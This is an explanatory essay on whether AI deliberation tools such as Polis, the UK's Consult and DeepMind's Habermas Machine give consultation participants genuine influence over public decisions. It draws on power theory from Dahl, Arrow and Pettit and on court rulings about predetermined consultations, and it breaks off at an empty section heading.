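# When AI deliberation tools should not be used: testing whether participants can influence the outcome

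## What AI deliberation tools do and where the decision is made

An AI deliberation tool is software that uses machine learning to collect, group, summarise, moderate or mediate the views of people considering a shared question. Councils, ministries and companies use these tools to hear from more people than their staff could read or listen to. The government, agency or company that orders a consultation, called the commissioning body, usually keeps the power to decide. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, gathered 50 cases from 22 countries for *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) and found that governments mostly adopt the tools ad hoc or as pilots, with local governments leading adoption.

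Suppose a city council owns an old swimming pool and asks residents what should happen to the site. Over four weeks, 9,000 people write in. AI software filters out spam, sorts the answers into themes and drafts a summary. Council staff check the summary against a few hundred of the original answers and find it accurate, and residents who read it recognise what they said. But a month before the consultation opened, the council had signed a contract to sell the site, so nothing residents wrote could have changed what happens to the pool.

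Participants have genuine influence if saying something different would have changed the outcome or made it more or less likely. They had no such influence here, for reasons unrelated to the software. Understanding why requires knowing what these tools do and when in a consultation they do it.

### The main kinds of tool

Polis, an open-source system, maps opinion from votes. Participants read short statements and mark each one agree, disagree or neutral, and they can add their own statements for others to vote on. The software groups people who voted alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support across all of them. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* includes a national Polis consultation that Sitra, a Finnish public innovation body, ran in 2024 with more than 18,000 participants. Polis can easily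 handle that many people because it works on votes, but its results mostly leave out the reasons behind them.

Other tools summarise free text. The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and analysing one with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months. The government's AI unit built a tool called Consult to find the themes in such responses and display them in dashboards. In a 2025 test on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, Consult identified themes well enough to speed up the analysts' review, though it struggled to spot themes missing from its list, and the analysts wanted more control over some steps. The OECD cites an estimate that Consult could save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year if every consultation used it. These savings come from reduced reading time and would be the same even if ministers never looked at the dashboards.

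Automated moderation comes earlier and screens out spam, hate speech and astroturfing (floods of fake contributions meant to look like a grassroots movement). A civil servant usually makes the final decision. This screening matters a good deal because a comment that the filter removes never reaches the summary.

The last kind of tool takes part in the discussion. In 2021, the Chilean Senate and Stanford University brought 514 people together online for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare, with an automated facilitator named Alice allocating speaking time. The participants formed a mini-public, which is a small group, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, that deliberates on a public question. *Forms of Mini-publics* (Escobar and Elstub, 2017) traces the format's legitimacy to the lottery, which gives everyone affected by the topic an equal chance of selection. Alice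 only managed turn-taking, but some automated mediators go further and write the group's position for it.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and tested in 2023. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Its users never talk to one another. Each deals privately with the software, much as the parties to a dispute deal with a mediator who walks between two rooms. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a round that takes about 15 minutes, typically with five people and one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

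1. Each participant takes five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from those opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidates, going by what that participant wrote.
4. The software counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements for the group to look at.
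5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and a real count picks the winner.
6. Each participant writes a critique of the winning statement. The software drafts revised statements with the critiques in hand, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 is the unusual part. To train the predicting model, the researchers broke earlier participants' rankings into pairs (this person preferred statement A to statement B). The model learned to score each statement for each person so that the probability of the person preferring A to B is e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. Sorting a person's 16 scores gives their predicted ballot, and every ballot counts equally.

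The researchers counted the votes with the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting that compares candidates in pairs. They wanted a rule that would not put drafts at a disadvantage for being similar. If four of the 16 drafts say almost the same thing, a simple count of first choices could split their supporters four ways and let a draft that fewer people like win.

*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, follows one group through a question on compulsory voting. The first winning statement was mostly against compulsory voting but acknowledged that it might have benefits. It also included a compromise that no participant had raised, that the government should spend money on raising turnout without coercion. The critiques led to small changes. By the end, four of the five participants agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote, and one still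 disagreed.

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were fellow participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine compares with professionals. Groups were also somewhat less divided after using the machine, with the gap between the shares on either side of a question widening by about eight percentage points on average. Groups that only read each other's opinions showed no such change.

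One of Tessler and colleagues' smaller experiments bears more directly on influence. Fifty groups wrote critiques as usual, then ranked revised statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher. This is good evidence that the critiques changed the statements in a direction the groups liked, because the two versions differed in almost nothing else.

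### From the remit to the public response

The group statement is one stage of a consultation, and a consultation with any claim to affect policy has at least five:

1. The remit, which is the question put to participants together with the limits on what they may propose or change. The commissioning body normally writes it.
2. The contributions: votes, comments, opinions, critiques.
3. The synthesis, meaning the summary, map of opinion or group statement that a tool makes from the contributions.
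4. The decision, which the commissioning body takes, or passes up to someone more senior.
5. The public response, in which the commissioning body tells participants what it did with their proposals and why.

Polis, Consult, moderation filters and the Habermas Machine are normally used in the contribution and synthesis stages, which come after the remit is set and before the decision is made. In the swimming pool case, these two stages worked very well.

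The remit alone can settle a great deal. If the council asks residents how to landscape the new flats, it has already decided to build them. newDemocracy's *UNDEF Handbook* (2018), a practitioners' guide to citizens' assemblies, makes the remit the first step in designing a project and also covers when not to hold an assembly at all. Chwalisz, in the OECD's 2020 principles for deliberative processes, asks for a clear task linked to a defined public problem and phrased as a neutral question in plain language. Under the same principles, the authority should commit publicly to responding to or acting on the recommendations in good time, and should then report on how it carries out the ones it accepted. An authority can meet the first commitment by responding without acting. When the OECD collected 289 deliberative processes for that study, a process met Chwalisz's criterion of policy impact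 if a public authority had started it and decision makers had agreed to respond to or act on the recommendations, so a process could qualify even if they rejected the recommendations.

AI can sometimes help at the ends of the chain, before participants deliberate and after they make their recommendations. *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies* (Barry), a guide from the non-profit that maintains Polis, recommends using the tool before an assembly meets, to choose or reframe the topic. Its example is vTaiwan, a Taiwanese programme for public input on policy, where participants helped to widen a discussion of how to regulate Uber to include the existing taxi industry. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) suggests that organisers and independent auditors use AI to compare participants' recommendations with what a legislature or agency later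 did, and publish the results. Both ideas seem sound, but they need a commissioning body that is willing to let participants change the question or let auditors trace its decisions.

Barry advises against using Polis late in a process because it cannot "affix a stamp of approval", and directs readers who want one to a referendum or to "demands of formal power". The OECD reports agreement in the research literature that AI tools cannot repair the disconnection between participation and decision-making. It attributes this disconnection to causes including a lack of political will, one-off exercises with no fixed place in government procedure, and consultations that officials hold only because the law requires them. The introduction to the same 2026 report notes that public authorities in many cases remain responsible for the final decision, even in the fullest form of participation the OECD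 defines, where citizens help to set the agenda and propose options.

Standards for the tools also tend to focus on the middle of the process, understandably, because that is where the new technology is. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* sets out five requirements for AI-assisted listening. Four concern the synthesis: fidelity to what people said, preservation of disagreement, traceability to the underlying evidence, and a way for the people represented to contest the result. Only the fifth, a clear connection between what is heard and consequential decisions, concerns the decision. A council could fully meet the first four while consulting residents about a pool it had already sold.

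It is hard to say how often that link fails, but people who work in the field do not treat failure as rare. *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) draws on nearly two decades of designing public meetings for American local governments. In Gordon's experience, which is only one practitioner's testimony, officials who have assembled people and collected their data are not inclined to use it, because they gain political power from holding the meeting and very little from analysing the results. The public's expectations are also low. In the OECD's 2023 trust survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation, a lower share than two years earlier.

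### What the Habermas Machine's participants affected

In post-session surveys, participants in the Habermas Machine experiments felt a majority of the time that they had affected the final outcome, and they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report this without a percentage in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* and take it as a sign that AI mediation can give people a sense of engagement and impact.

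The participants were probably right, because "outcome" meant the group statement produced at the end of a session, and the experiment with the critiques shows that their words shaped such statements. But no public decision followed. The researchers had written the questions themselves, with a language model's help, and there was no commissioning body with a decision to make.

This holds even for the part of the study that most resembled politics. In April and May 2023 the team held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs civic lotteries, had recruited them to match the UK population. (The OECD gives the assembly's size as 5,734, which is the total for all the experiments.) Over three one-hour sessions they discussed nine questions, including Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage, without the expert testimony that such assemblies normally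 hear. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. This result shows how opinions moved in mediated discussion, but the participants were not deciding British asylum policy.

The experiment is now some years old, and its language models were small even for 2023. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that one could build a similar mediator from ordinary chatbots, and that far larger groups are technically feasible. They treat the system's statements as proposals that people can criticise, amend, approve or reject, and do not intend the system to produce binding policy by itself.

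The researchers leave open whether participants would deliberate in good faith "in the presence of genuine political stakes". This doubt is serious because the machine treats each written opinion as sincere and uses it to predict that person's ballot. In a paid research session, nobody gains much by misstating a view. But a landlord whose answer might help set next year's rent rules has a reason to exaggerate, and with practice might learn which exaggerations change the group statement. Connecting the statement to a decision would give participants real influence, but it would also change the conditions under which the researchers showed that the tool works.

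## What counts as genuine influence

A formula makes the definition of genuine influence more exact. Write the decision as

D = f(X, C)

where D is what the commissioning body decides, X is what participants say, and C is everything else that bears on the decision, such as the budget, the law, pressure from lobbyists and the officials' own preferences. Participants have genuine influence if, with C unchanged, some other input they could realistically have given would have changed D or its probability. If there is no such input, f is constant in X, and the consultation made no difference to the decision.

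"Realistically" excludes influence that is only technically possible. A council might be willing to drop a road scheme only if every respondent opposed it, knowing that this has never happened in a consultation. Its decision depends on X in principle, but residents have no practical way to change it.

An AI deliberation tool turns participants' contributions into a synthesis, and the commissioning body then makes a decision based on that synthesis and everything else it considers. Participants can influence the outcome only if the synthesis depends on their contributions and the decision depends on the synthesis. In the swimming pool case, the decision would have been the same whatever the synthesis contained, and in the Habermas Machine experiments there was no decision step.

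### Two councils and a bus route

Suppose two councils each have to choose between bus routes A and B, and 70% of participants in each town favour A. The first council's choice depends on whether it gets a regional grant, and nobody on the council reads the responses. The second council weighs residents' views against the cost.

| | Chance of A if most participants favour A | Chance of A if most favour B | Difference |
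|---|---|---|---|
| First council | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Second council | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed this difference as a measure of power in *The Concept of Power* (1957). In his example, a student has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a professor's polite request leaves that chance unchanged, the professor has no power by that means. If a threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, the professor's power is 0.98.

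With the first council, the 70% who favour A get their preferred route nine times in ten and the other 30% get theirs one time in ten, so an average of 66% of participants get the route they wanted. With the second council, the average is 68%. Someone who checked only whether decisions matched what people said could hardly tell the two councils apart. If 70% favoured B instead, the difference would be clear, with an average of 34% getting the route they wanted from the first council and 54% from the second.

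Participants can also have influence and still not get what they asked for. When most of them ask the second council for B, it still chooses A two times in five. So whether a council adopts or rejects a recommendation does not prove whether participants influenced the decision.

All these probabilities describe what would happen if participants said something different and nothing else changed. Dahl avoided causation, which he thought would raise messy philosophical problems, and defined his measure using ordinary conditional probabilities. That is risky for consultations. For example, after a flood, residents ask for better drains and councils pay for them. Across many towns, councils might fund drainage in 80% of the cases where residents ask for it and 20% of those where they don't, even if no official opened the responses. The flood causes both the requests and the funding, so it belongs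 in C. Dahl does require some connection between the two parties before he attributes power to either, which would deal with this case, provided someone checks whether the responses reached a decision-maker.

### Outcomes that no input can change

The economist Kenneth Arrow used the word *imposed* for decisions like the pool sale in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, a 1950 article on how a group might combine its members' preferences into one ranking. A procedure is imposed if, for some pair of options, the group can never rank the second above the first, even when every member does. The council would have sold the pool even if all 9,000 residents had asked to keep it. Arrow required that a procedure not be imposed, as part of an idea he called citizens' sovereignty.

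In the extreme case, a procedure produces the same ranking whatever anyone wants. Arrow called this Platonic, after the philosophical tradition in which the social good exists independently of people's desires, and remarked that such a philosophy had been used to justify government by an elite. An agency that treats its policy as simply the correct answer is in this position. The policy may be correct, but the agency cannot also say that participants shaped it.

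Under Arrow's definition, a procedure is imposed if the choice between even one pair of options is fixed in advance. That is too strict for most consultations, and stricter than his argument requires. The argument still works if some choices are fixed, as long as three options remain with no constraint on the choice between any two of them. A hospital trust can rule out closing its emergency department and still consult openly on three sites for a new clinic.

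The article is famous for proving that no procedure can meet all of Arrow's conditions at once. (Later versions differ slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, for example, lists Weak Pareto, which requires the procedure to respect unanimous preferences.) Genuine influence is still possible under the theorem. Majority voting gives voters plenty of it, but with three options, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, which leaves the group with no consistent ranking.

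A decision can also respond to participants' input while depending on only one person's part of it, and Arrow included a separate condition against dictatorship to rule this out. Suppose a planning department reads 2,000 submissions and always does what the largest landowner asks. The claim that "participants influenced the plan" would be true but misleading to nearly everyone who took part, so anyone claiming influence should specify which participants had it.

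### One person's influence and the group's

Participants in a large consultation can have genuine influence as a group, even though no single answer is likely to change the outcome. Suppose a council follows the majority, and 6,300 residents favour route A while 2,700 favour B. Any one of them could have switched sides without changing the result, but if 1,801 of the A supporters had switched, B would have won.

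An individual voter's influence can be measured as the probability that they could reverse the outcome by reversing their own vote, if everybody votes by tossing a coin. L. S. Penrose developed this measure in the 1940s and 1950s, and *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) explains it. For 9,001 voters under majority rule, the probability is about 0.8%. If each of the other voters favours one of the two options with probability 0.55, it falls to practically zero.

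An evaluator has to assess a group's influence directly, by asking what would have happened if a realistic number of participants had said something different. Adding up the members' individual influence does not give the group's influence. Under the rule that the European Community's Council of Ministers used from 1958, France and Germany each had a voting power of 0.3125 and Belgium had 0.1875, for a total of 0.8125. If the three had bound themselves to vote as a bloc, the bloc's power would have been 0.75.

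That Council also had a member, Luxembourg, whose vote could not affect the outcome from 1958 to 1972 under the rule that a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. The other countries' votes always added up to an even number, so Luxembourg's single vote could never turn 11 into 12. Yet Luxembourg was on the winning side in 32 of the 64 ways the six members could vote.

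### Agreement without influence

Luxembourg got results it voted for but had no influence over them. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a paper on voting rules, builds on the political philosopher Brian Barry's equation, in which success equals decisiveness plus luck. Success is the chance of getting the result one voted for, decisiveness is the chance of getting that result and having cast a crucial vote, and luck is the difference between the two. Luxembourg's decisiveness was zero, so all of its success was luck.

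The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page argue that ordinary Americans are in a somewhat similar position. Policy often matches what average citizens want because economic elites often want the same thing, which Gilens and Page call "democracy by coincidence". According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, they find that the two groups disagree on matters as important as tax policy and corporate regulation, so ordinary citizens' losses are not trivial. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) disputes the causal inference and notes that the preferences of wealthy and average citizens are highly correlated in the same dataset. Consultations have this problem too. When officials and participants mostly want the same thing, few cases can show whose wishes drove the decision, so estimating influence from the records takes more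 than counting how often decisions matched what participants wanted.

For the most part, residents seem to want a decent bus service and not to care much whether they caused it. *Success versus decisiveness* argues similarly that voters have more reason to care about getting the result they voted for than about being crucial to it. But if a decision matches what residents want only by luck, the match will last only as long as the coincidence does, and the commissioning body cannot use it to claim that participants shaped the decision.

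### Felt influence and control

Felt influence is participants' belief that they affected the outcome. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but most people would think him ill if he claimed to have caused this. A resident who asks for route A and then sees the first council choose it has no better grounds for feeling influential, though this mistake is much easier to make. Residents can also underestimate their influence, because they rarely see the earlier drafts that their comments changed.

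Control requires more than influence. The philosopher Philip Pettit illustrates this with a man who tries to direct traffic with hand signals (the example is retold on the website of the IEET, a technology ethics think tank). If he is not a police officer, he can influence the traffic but not control it, because drivers will presumably brake or swerve but will not go where he points. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit therefore wants people to have both an influence on the state and a say in its direction. In *Democratic control* (2013), a chapter of the same book, he says that people control the state only if their influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable.

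Influence can even produce the opposite of what a person wants. Dahl describes a son who would have stayed home, but who always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. Dahl calls this negative power. Residents would have the same kind of power over a council that became more committed to its plans whenever they campaigned against them. This counts as influence by the counterfactual definition, but residents would not want it. Arrow excluded such cases by requiring that an option not do worse when it rises in people's rankings and nothing else changes. He thought this condition and the ban on imposed outcomes together expressed citizens' sovereignty, which brings his idea fairly close to Pettit's.

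Participants can affect an AI tool's summary without being able to steer it, for example when a small change of wording moves a comment from one theme to another.

Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, is more concerned with how much influence people have compared with one another. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) reports his view that everyone subject to a decision should have as much opportunity as anyone else for informed, autonomous influence over it. None of the 9,000 residents who wrote about the pool had any influence, so they were equal with one another but not with the councillors who had signed the contract.

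For formal voting procedures, Kolodny accepts a weaker requirement: two people's votes must be equally likely to decide the outcome, assuming every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Kolodny admits that this assumption is unrealistic and that a permanent minority could meet this requirement while having little real influence. So giving every participant's ballot the same weight, as the Habermas Machine does, secures only formal equality.

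### Consultation and consent

Consent is agreement by people who could have refused and whose refusal would certainly have stopped the proposal. Influence requires only that a different answer would have changed the probability of the outcome. The second bus council's process falls well short of the standard for consent, because residents who oppose route A still get it two times in five. If most residents favour A and the council builds it, the council can say that they influenced the choice and agreed with it, but not that they consented.

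Taking part in a consultation does not imply consent to the project. A resident who fills in a form about the landscaping around new flats has not thereby agreed to the flats being built.

The best-known example of a right to refuse is free, prior and informed consent, a principle in the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007). "Free" means without coercion, "prior" means before the decision, and "informed" means with the relevant facts. The declaration prohibits relocating indigenous peoples from their lands without this consent. For new laws and administrative measures that may affect them, it asks states to consult them in good faith *in order to obtain* consent. Governments and indigenous groups have long disagreed about whether a state may go ahead if they refuse, which would make the process a consultation rather than a right to refuse.

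A right to refuse gives people protection that a measure of average influence can miss. Suppose five communities must all approve a dam, and each is equally likely to say yes or no. A community that says no always gets its way, while one that says yes gets its way only if the other four agree, which happens one time in 16. The chance that its vote decides the outcome is also one in 16. If a simple majority could approve the dam, that chance would rise to six in 16, but the other communities could then impose the dam on it. This is why *Success versus decisiveness* treats approval and rejection separately, with special attention to the risk of having a proposal imposed against one's vote.

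Two recent works on AI emphasise this kind of power. Freese (2026), in *Consultation Is Not Co-Determination*, a short opinion piece about AI in the workplace, describes surveys, listening sessions and AI councils through which staff can help make a rollout smoother. In Freese's view, staff can much less often stop the rollout, set conditions that management had not already accepted, or negotiate who receives the gains. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing for a public "right to AI", warn of "participation-washing", in which organisers invite people to take part without giving them real decision-making power or following through. Both works present plausible arguments rather than measurements. But people with no formal power can still change a decision, as the second council's residents do, so the lack of a veto does not show that a consultation made no difference.

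Those residents lack security. Pettit describes an employer who could fire people for speaking out about the government but chooses at election time to let them say what they like. They can do so only because the employer permits it. A council that listens because its current leader likes to listen gives residents influence on similar terms, and the next leader could withdraw it without breaking any rule. When Pettit asks for "unconditioned" influence, part of what he means is that it should not depend on this kind of permission.

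Few public decisions could go ahead if everyone affected had a veto. For people who lose, Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test". If the state decides to build a prison next to someone's home, that person should have good reason to think this was bad luck, meaning that a properly working system would have made the same decision even without any hostility towards them. This, too, is a counterfactual test, and a decision can pass it even if the losers don't believe that it does. People disagree about how much more than this participants are owed. Some scales rank forms of participation by how much power they give participants. Critics such as the philosopher Cristina Lafont object to letting small selected groups decide for everyone else.

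### When officials anticipate objections

Suppose officials want to close a branch library. They expect an outcry, so they drop the plan before the consultation on next year's budget opens. Nobody mentions the library in the responses, and it stays open.

Dahl's first condition for power is a time lag, meaning that the act has to come before the response. The officials decided about the library before anyone wrote in, so by this condition the consultation had no influence. Residents still influenced the decision, because the officials would have closed the branch if they had expected indifference. But that influence came from what the officials already knew about residents, which belongs in C, and it would have existed without any consultation.

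The answer is different if the officials dropped the plan *because* the consultation was coming. Something similar happens in the European Union's Council of Ministers, where negotiators amend proposals for so long that the final vote is often almost a formality. Felsenthal and Machover reply that voting power still matters there, because the voting rule influences the whole negotiation. A consultation can also influence officials before it takes place, but only if an unwelcome result would have consequences for them, since officials who can safely ignore an outcry have little reason to avoid one.

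One useful test is whether an unexpected response would have changed the decision. Suppose many residents had written that they would give up the library to keep the evening buses. If the officials would then have reconsidered, participants can still influence the decision, and the officials had simply predicted their views correctly. If the officials would have gone ahead anyway, the consultation added nothing, however well they knew their town. The same test applies to software that predicts opinions. In the Habermas Machine, for example, participants can still overrule the predictions when they rank the statements themselves.

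Officials can claim afterwards that they anticipated objections, whether or not they did, so it helps to check the dates. Dahl imagines a company whose president announces each new policy and is immediately obeyed, until an investigation shows that every policy first came from the head of sales. An early draft budget that closed the library, followed by a memo citing likely objections, would be decent evidence that officials anticipated them, while a press release saying that the council has always listened would be almost no evidence.

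### When participants can change only the details

If a council asks residents how to landscape the new flats and plants the trees they choose, the residents have had genuine influence over the trees but none over whether the flats were built. In Arrow's terms, the council has imposed flats over no flats while leaving the choice of garden free. Dahl used the *scope* of someone's power to mean the range of responses they can affect, and thought that saying only that one party has power over another tells us very little.

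Some details are too minor to count. Pettit treats two versions of an option as different options only if the difference matters to the person choosing, or counts by convention as mattering. Someone who wants to put a view to a newspaper, for example, doesn't usually care whether it goes by letter or by email. Similarly, a company that has already bought AI scheduling software probably gives staff no influence worth reporting if it lets them choose only whether alerts come by text or by email. But letting them decide whether the software may cancel a shift at a day's notice gives them a say over something that may affect their lives more than the purchase did.

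There is no general way to weigh a large effect on a small matter against a small effect on a large one. Dahl compared his own ability to get ten students to an exam on a Friday afternoon with the New Haven police's ability to stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He concluded that any answer about who had more power would be arbitrary unless one was willing to treat the two relationships as comparable. A single score for "citizen influence" would have the same problem. A commissioning body can be more exact by reporting influence over each choice separately. It could say, for example, that residents had no influence over whether to build, a little over the number of affordable flats, and nearly all the influence over the trees.

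## Finding out whether the decision is still open

A decision is open if the commissioning body can still choose another option and is willing to. The council that sold its swimming pool before asking residents about the site could no longer choose what to do with it. Unwillingness is harder to detect, because officials may have made up their minds without signing anything.

Courts have the most developed rules for judging whether a decision is still open, because people who lose out sometimes sue over the consultation before it. Judges can also order public bodies to hand over internal emails, which participants almost never see.

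### The Gunning principles

In 1985 an English judge cancelled a decision by the London borough of Brent to close two schools, because Brent had consulted the parents unlawfully. He accepted four requirements that a barrister named Sedley had proposed. Lawyers call them the Gunning principles, after the case:

1. The consultation takes place while the proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. The proposer gives enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond to it.
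3. People have enough time to do so.
4. The decision-maker conscientiously takes the responses into account before finalising the decision.

The first principle concerns whether the decision is still open. Breaches of the second and third can come from carelessness, but they are also likely when a body doesn't intend to change anything. The fourth applies once the responses are in. Whether an official who reads only an AI summary has met it is a separate question.

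The UK Supreme Court endorsed all four in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Until April 2013, a national scheme excused poorer households in England from some or all of their council tax, a local property tax. Parliament abolished the scheme and required each council to design a replacement and consult on it, while the government cut the funding by about 10%. About 36,000 households in Haringey, a third of the north London borough, were receiving this help. The council proposed to pass the whole shortfall on to claimants of working age, who would lose roughly a fifth of their support.

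Haringey delivered a letter and a booklet to all 36,000 households. In the letter, it presented the loss of support as a consequence of the government's cut, and in the questionnaire it asked whether to spread the loss equally or protect some groups. It never mentioned that it could raise council tax, cut services or draw on its reserves, which stood at £76.8 million. Yet 58% of English councils had covered some or all of the shortfall by means other than cutting support.

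The five judges agreed that the consultation was unlawful. Lord Reed concluded that there had been "no consultation on the fundamental basis of the scheme", because Haringey had disguised its own choice as an inevitable result of the government's. The lower courts had excused the council because they thought the alternatives were reasonably obvious. Lord Wilson replied that even if residents knew about the alternatives, Haringey had in effect told them that those alternatives were irrelevant.

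The responses support this. Haringey received 1,251 questionnaires and 36 letters and emails, of which at least 10 suggested cutting services and at least 11 suggested raising council tax, together under 2% of the total. A theme-finding tool such as the government's Consult could have reported this figure accurately, and an official could then have taken it to mean that residents had little interest in the alternatives. So it makes sense to read the material participants were given before any summary of what they said.

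Haringey could have been fair by adding a few lines. Birmingham proposed a similar scheme, but told residents that it could keep support at the old level by raising council tax by about 4.4%, cutting services, or doing some of each. It explained why it was reluctant to do any of these and asked residents what they thought. The UK Supreme Court cited Birmingham's consultation papers as an example of a fair presentation.

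### Preference and predetermination

Birmingham had a preferred option and said so, which the law allows. A preference can still change, whereas predetermination means having a closed mind before consulting. In the 1980s, Gateshead wanted to replace its school sixth forms with separate colleges. Parents sued over the consultation and lost because Gateshead had made clear what the other options were.

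This rule seems right. Officials who have worked on a problem for a year will have a view, and banning them from stating it would mostly lead them to hide it. People also find it easier to respond to a definite proposal than to an open question.

An outsider may not be able to tell a decision-maker who has a preference but could still be persuaded from one who could not. The final choice does not show which of the two bus councils was listening, so an outsider has to look at what each council did and wrote beforehand.

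### What the benefits consultation was for

The High Court judgment in *Clifford v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2025) is unusually useful here because the judge had so many of the government's internal papers. In September 2023 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions consulted on tightening the Work Capability Assessment, which decides what support people get when illness or disability limits their work, and what they must do in return. Ministers presented the changes as a way to help people into jobs now that more of them could work from home. Ellen Clifford, a disabled campaigner, challenged the consultation.

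Mr Justice Calver found that saving money on benefits was at least as strong a motive as getting people into work, and that the department should have said so. The main text of the consultation paper did not mention that claimants who lost the most protected status would lose about £390 a month. A simplified version gave the misleading impression that the department would not take money away. The department later estimated that about 457,000 people would face lower benefits or stricter conditions, and that 15,000 more people would find work.

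The papers show how the department arrived at its public case:

- On 30 June, officials advised that they would need strong evidence for the changes in order to establish "a rationale beyond cost-savings".
- That summer, officials also warned that announcing the changes in the autumn would breach the Gunning principles, because there was too little time to consult properly. They recommended waiting until spring.
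- The timetable for August included time to "source evidence to justify consultation".
- An email of 11 August, recording the minister's comments, discussed a safeguard for claimants whose health would be at substantial risk. It favoured including an option to abolish the safeguard. If the consultation went badly, ministers could amend it instead and say that they had listened.
- The consultation closed on 30 October, after less than eight weeks. The government published its decisions 23 days later, on the day of the Autumn Statement, when the Chancellor announces tax and spending plans.

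The government decided to amend the safeguard rather than abolish it. Anyone comparing the proposals with the decision would probably have counted this as a concession to respondents. It may have been one, since the email tied the retreat to a hostile reception, and a friendlier reception might have led to abolition. But ministers had prepared the concession before anyone responded, partly for appearances, so it is poor evidence that respondents' arguments changed anyone's mind.

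Clifford's case concerned only the second and third Gunning principles, reasons and time, so the judge ruled the consultation unlawful without having to decide whether ministers had closed minds. The judge also set a good example for weighing evidence by preferring documents written at the time to a senior civil servant's testimony that savings had been a secondary benefit.

Clifford's lawyers had to apply to the court to obtain the 11 August email, but outsiders had worked out a good deal without it. The performers' union Equity wrote in its consultation response that the timeline seemed designed to allow an announcement at the Autumn Statement. Publicly available dates supported this reading, because the department was rushing to consult on changes it did not plan to introduce before 2025.

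### Contracts that come before participation

The Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on the public's rights in environmental matters, sets what sounds like a stricter rule on timing, requiring participation to come early, "when all options are open". A compliance committee hears complaints that countries have broken the treaty.

One complaint concerned a 2013 decision to extend the operating life of a major project. According to ClientEarth's *New findings Aarhus Convention applies to life time extensions of major projects*, a 2006 agreement had already set the end date and created rights to compensation. Participation just before the 2013 decision would therefore have been too late. The public should have been able to participate before the 2006 agreement, even though it was a contract and not a permit.

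As in the swimming pool example, the document that closes a decision may not have "decision" in its title. A decision closes when changing course becomes impossible or very expensive. Late participation is common enough in the committee's work that the European Environmental Bureau (2026), a network of environmental groups, has a separate heading in its compendium of findings for participation after construction has started or finished.

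"All options" would be hard to satisfy if read literally, because governments usually decide on large projects in stages. They might decide whether to build a railway, then where, then how to limit the noise. ClientEarth's *New Aarhus findings ACCC/C/2014/100 UK* summarises a UK case in which the committee accepted that the treaty does not prescribe the options for such staged procedures. A workable test is whether people could take part before the stage at which each option closed. Residents who hear about the railway only when noise barriers are discussed have missed the most important stage, when the government decided whether to build it.

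### Officials who could only take notes

Canadian courts have dealt with officials who listened carefully but had no power to act on what they heard. The company Trans Mountain wanted to nearly triple the capacity of its oil pipeline from Alberta to the Pacific coast, to 890,000 barrels a day. The Canadian government has a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that may harm their rights. The federal cabinet approved the expansion in November 2016, and several First Nations challenged the approval in court.

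In *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018), the Federal Court of Appeal cancelled the approval of the Trans Mountain pipeline expansion, partly because the government had not consulted First Nations adequately and partly because the environmental review had left out the extra tanker traffic. The court found that the government had acted in good faith, given early notice, paid participants to take part and chosen a reasonable procedure. The consultation failed in its last phase, when federal officials met the First Nations after the energy regulator had issued its report.

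Those officials mostly wrote down concerns and promised to pass them to the cabinet. The Coldwater Indian Band, for example, feared for the aquifer that supplies its drinking water and preferred a route further west. Officials said they would not analyse other routes themselves but would report the band's concerns. The band asked what the point of consultation was if it produced only a summary for the cabinet. The judges held that meaningful dialogue required somebody with the power to do more than take notes.

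The government also wrongly believed that the cabinet had no legal power to impose conditions on the company beyond those the regulator had recommended. A decision-maker who sincerely believes that an option is unavailable will reject it as reliably as one who is hostile to it, so good faith does not guarantee that a decision is open.

An AI tool that summarises contributions does much the same job as these note-takers. It may be faster and more accurate, but a person with authority still has to respond to the summary's contents.

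### The second approval and the question of a veto

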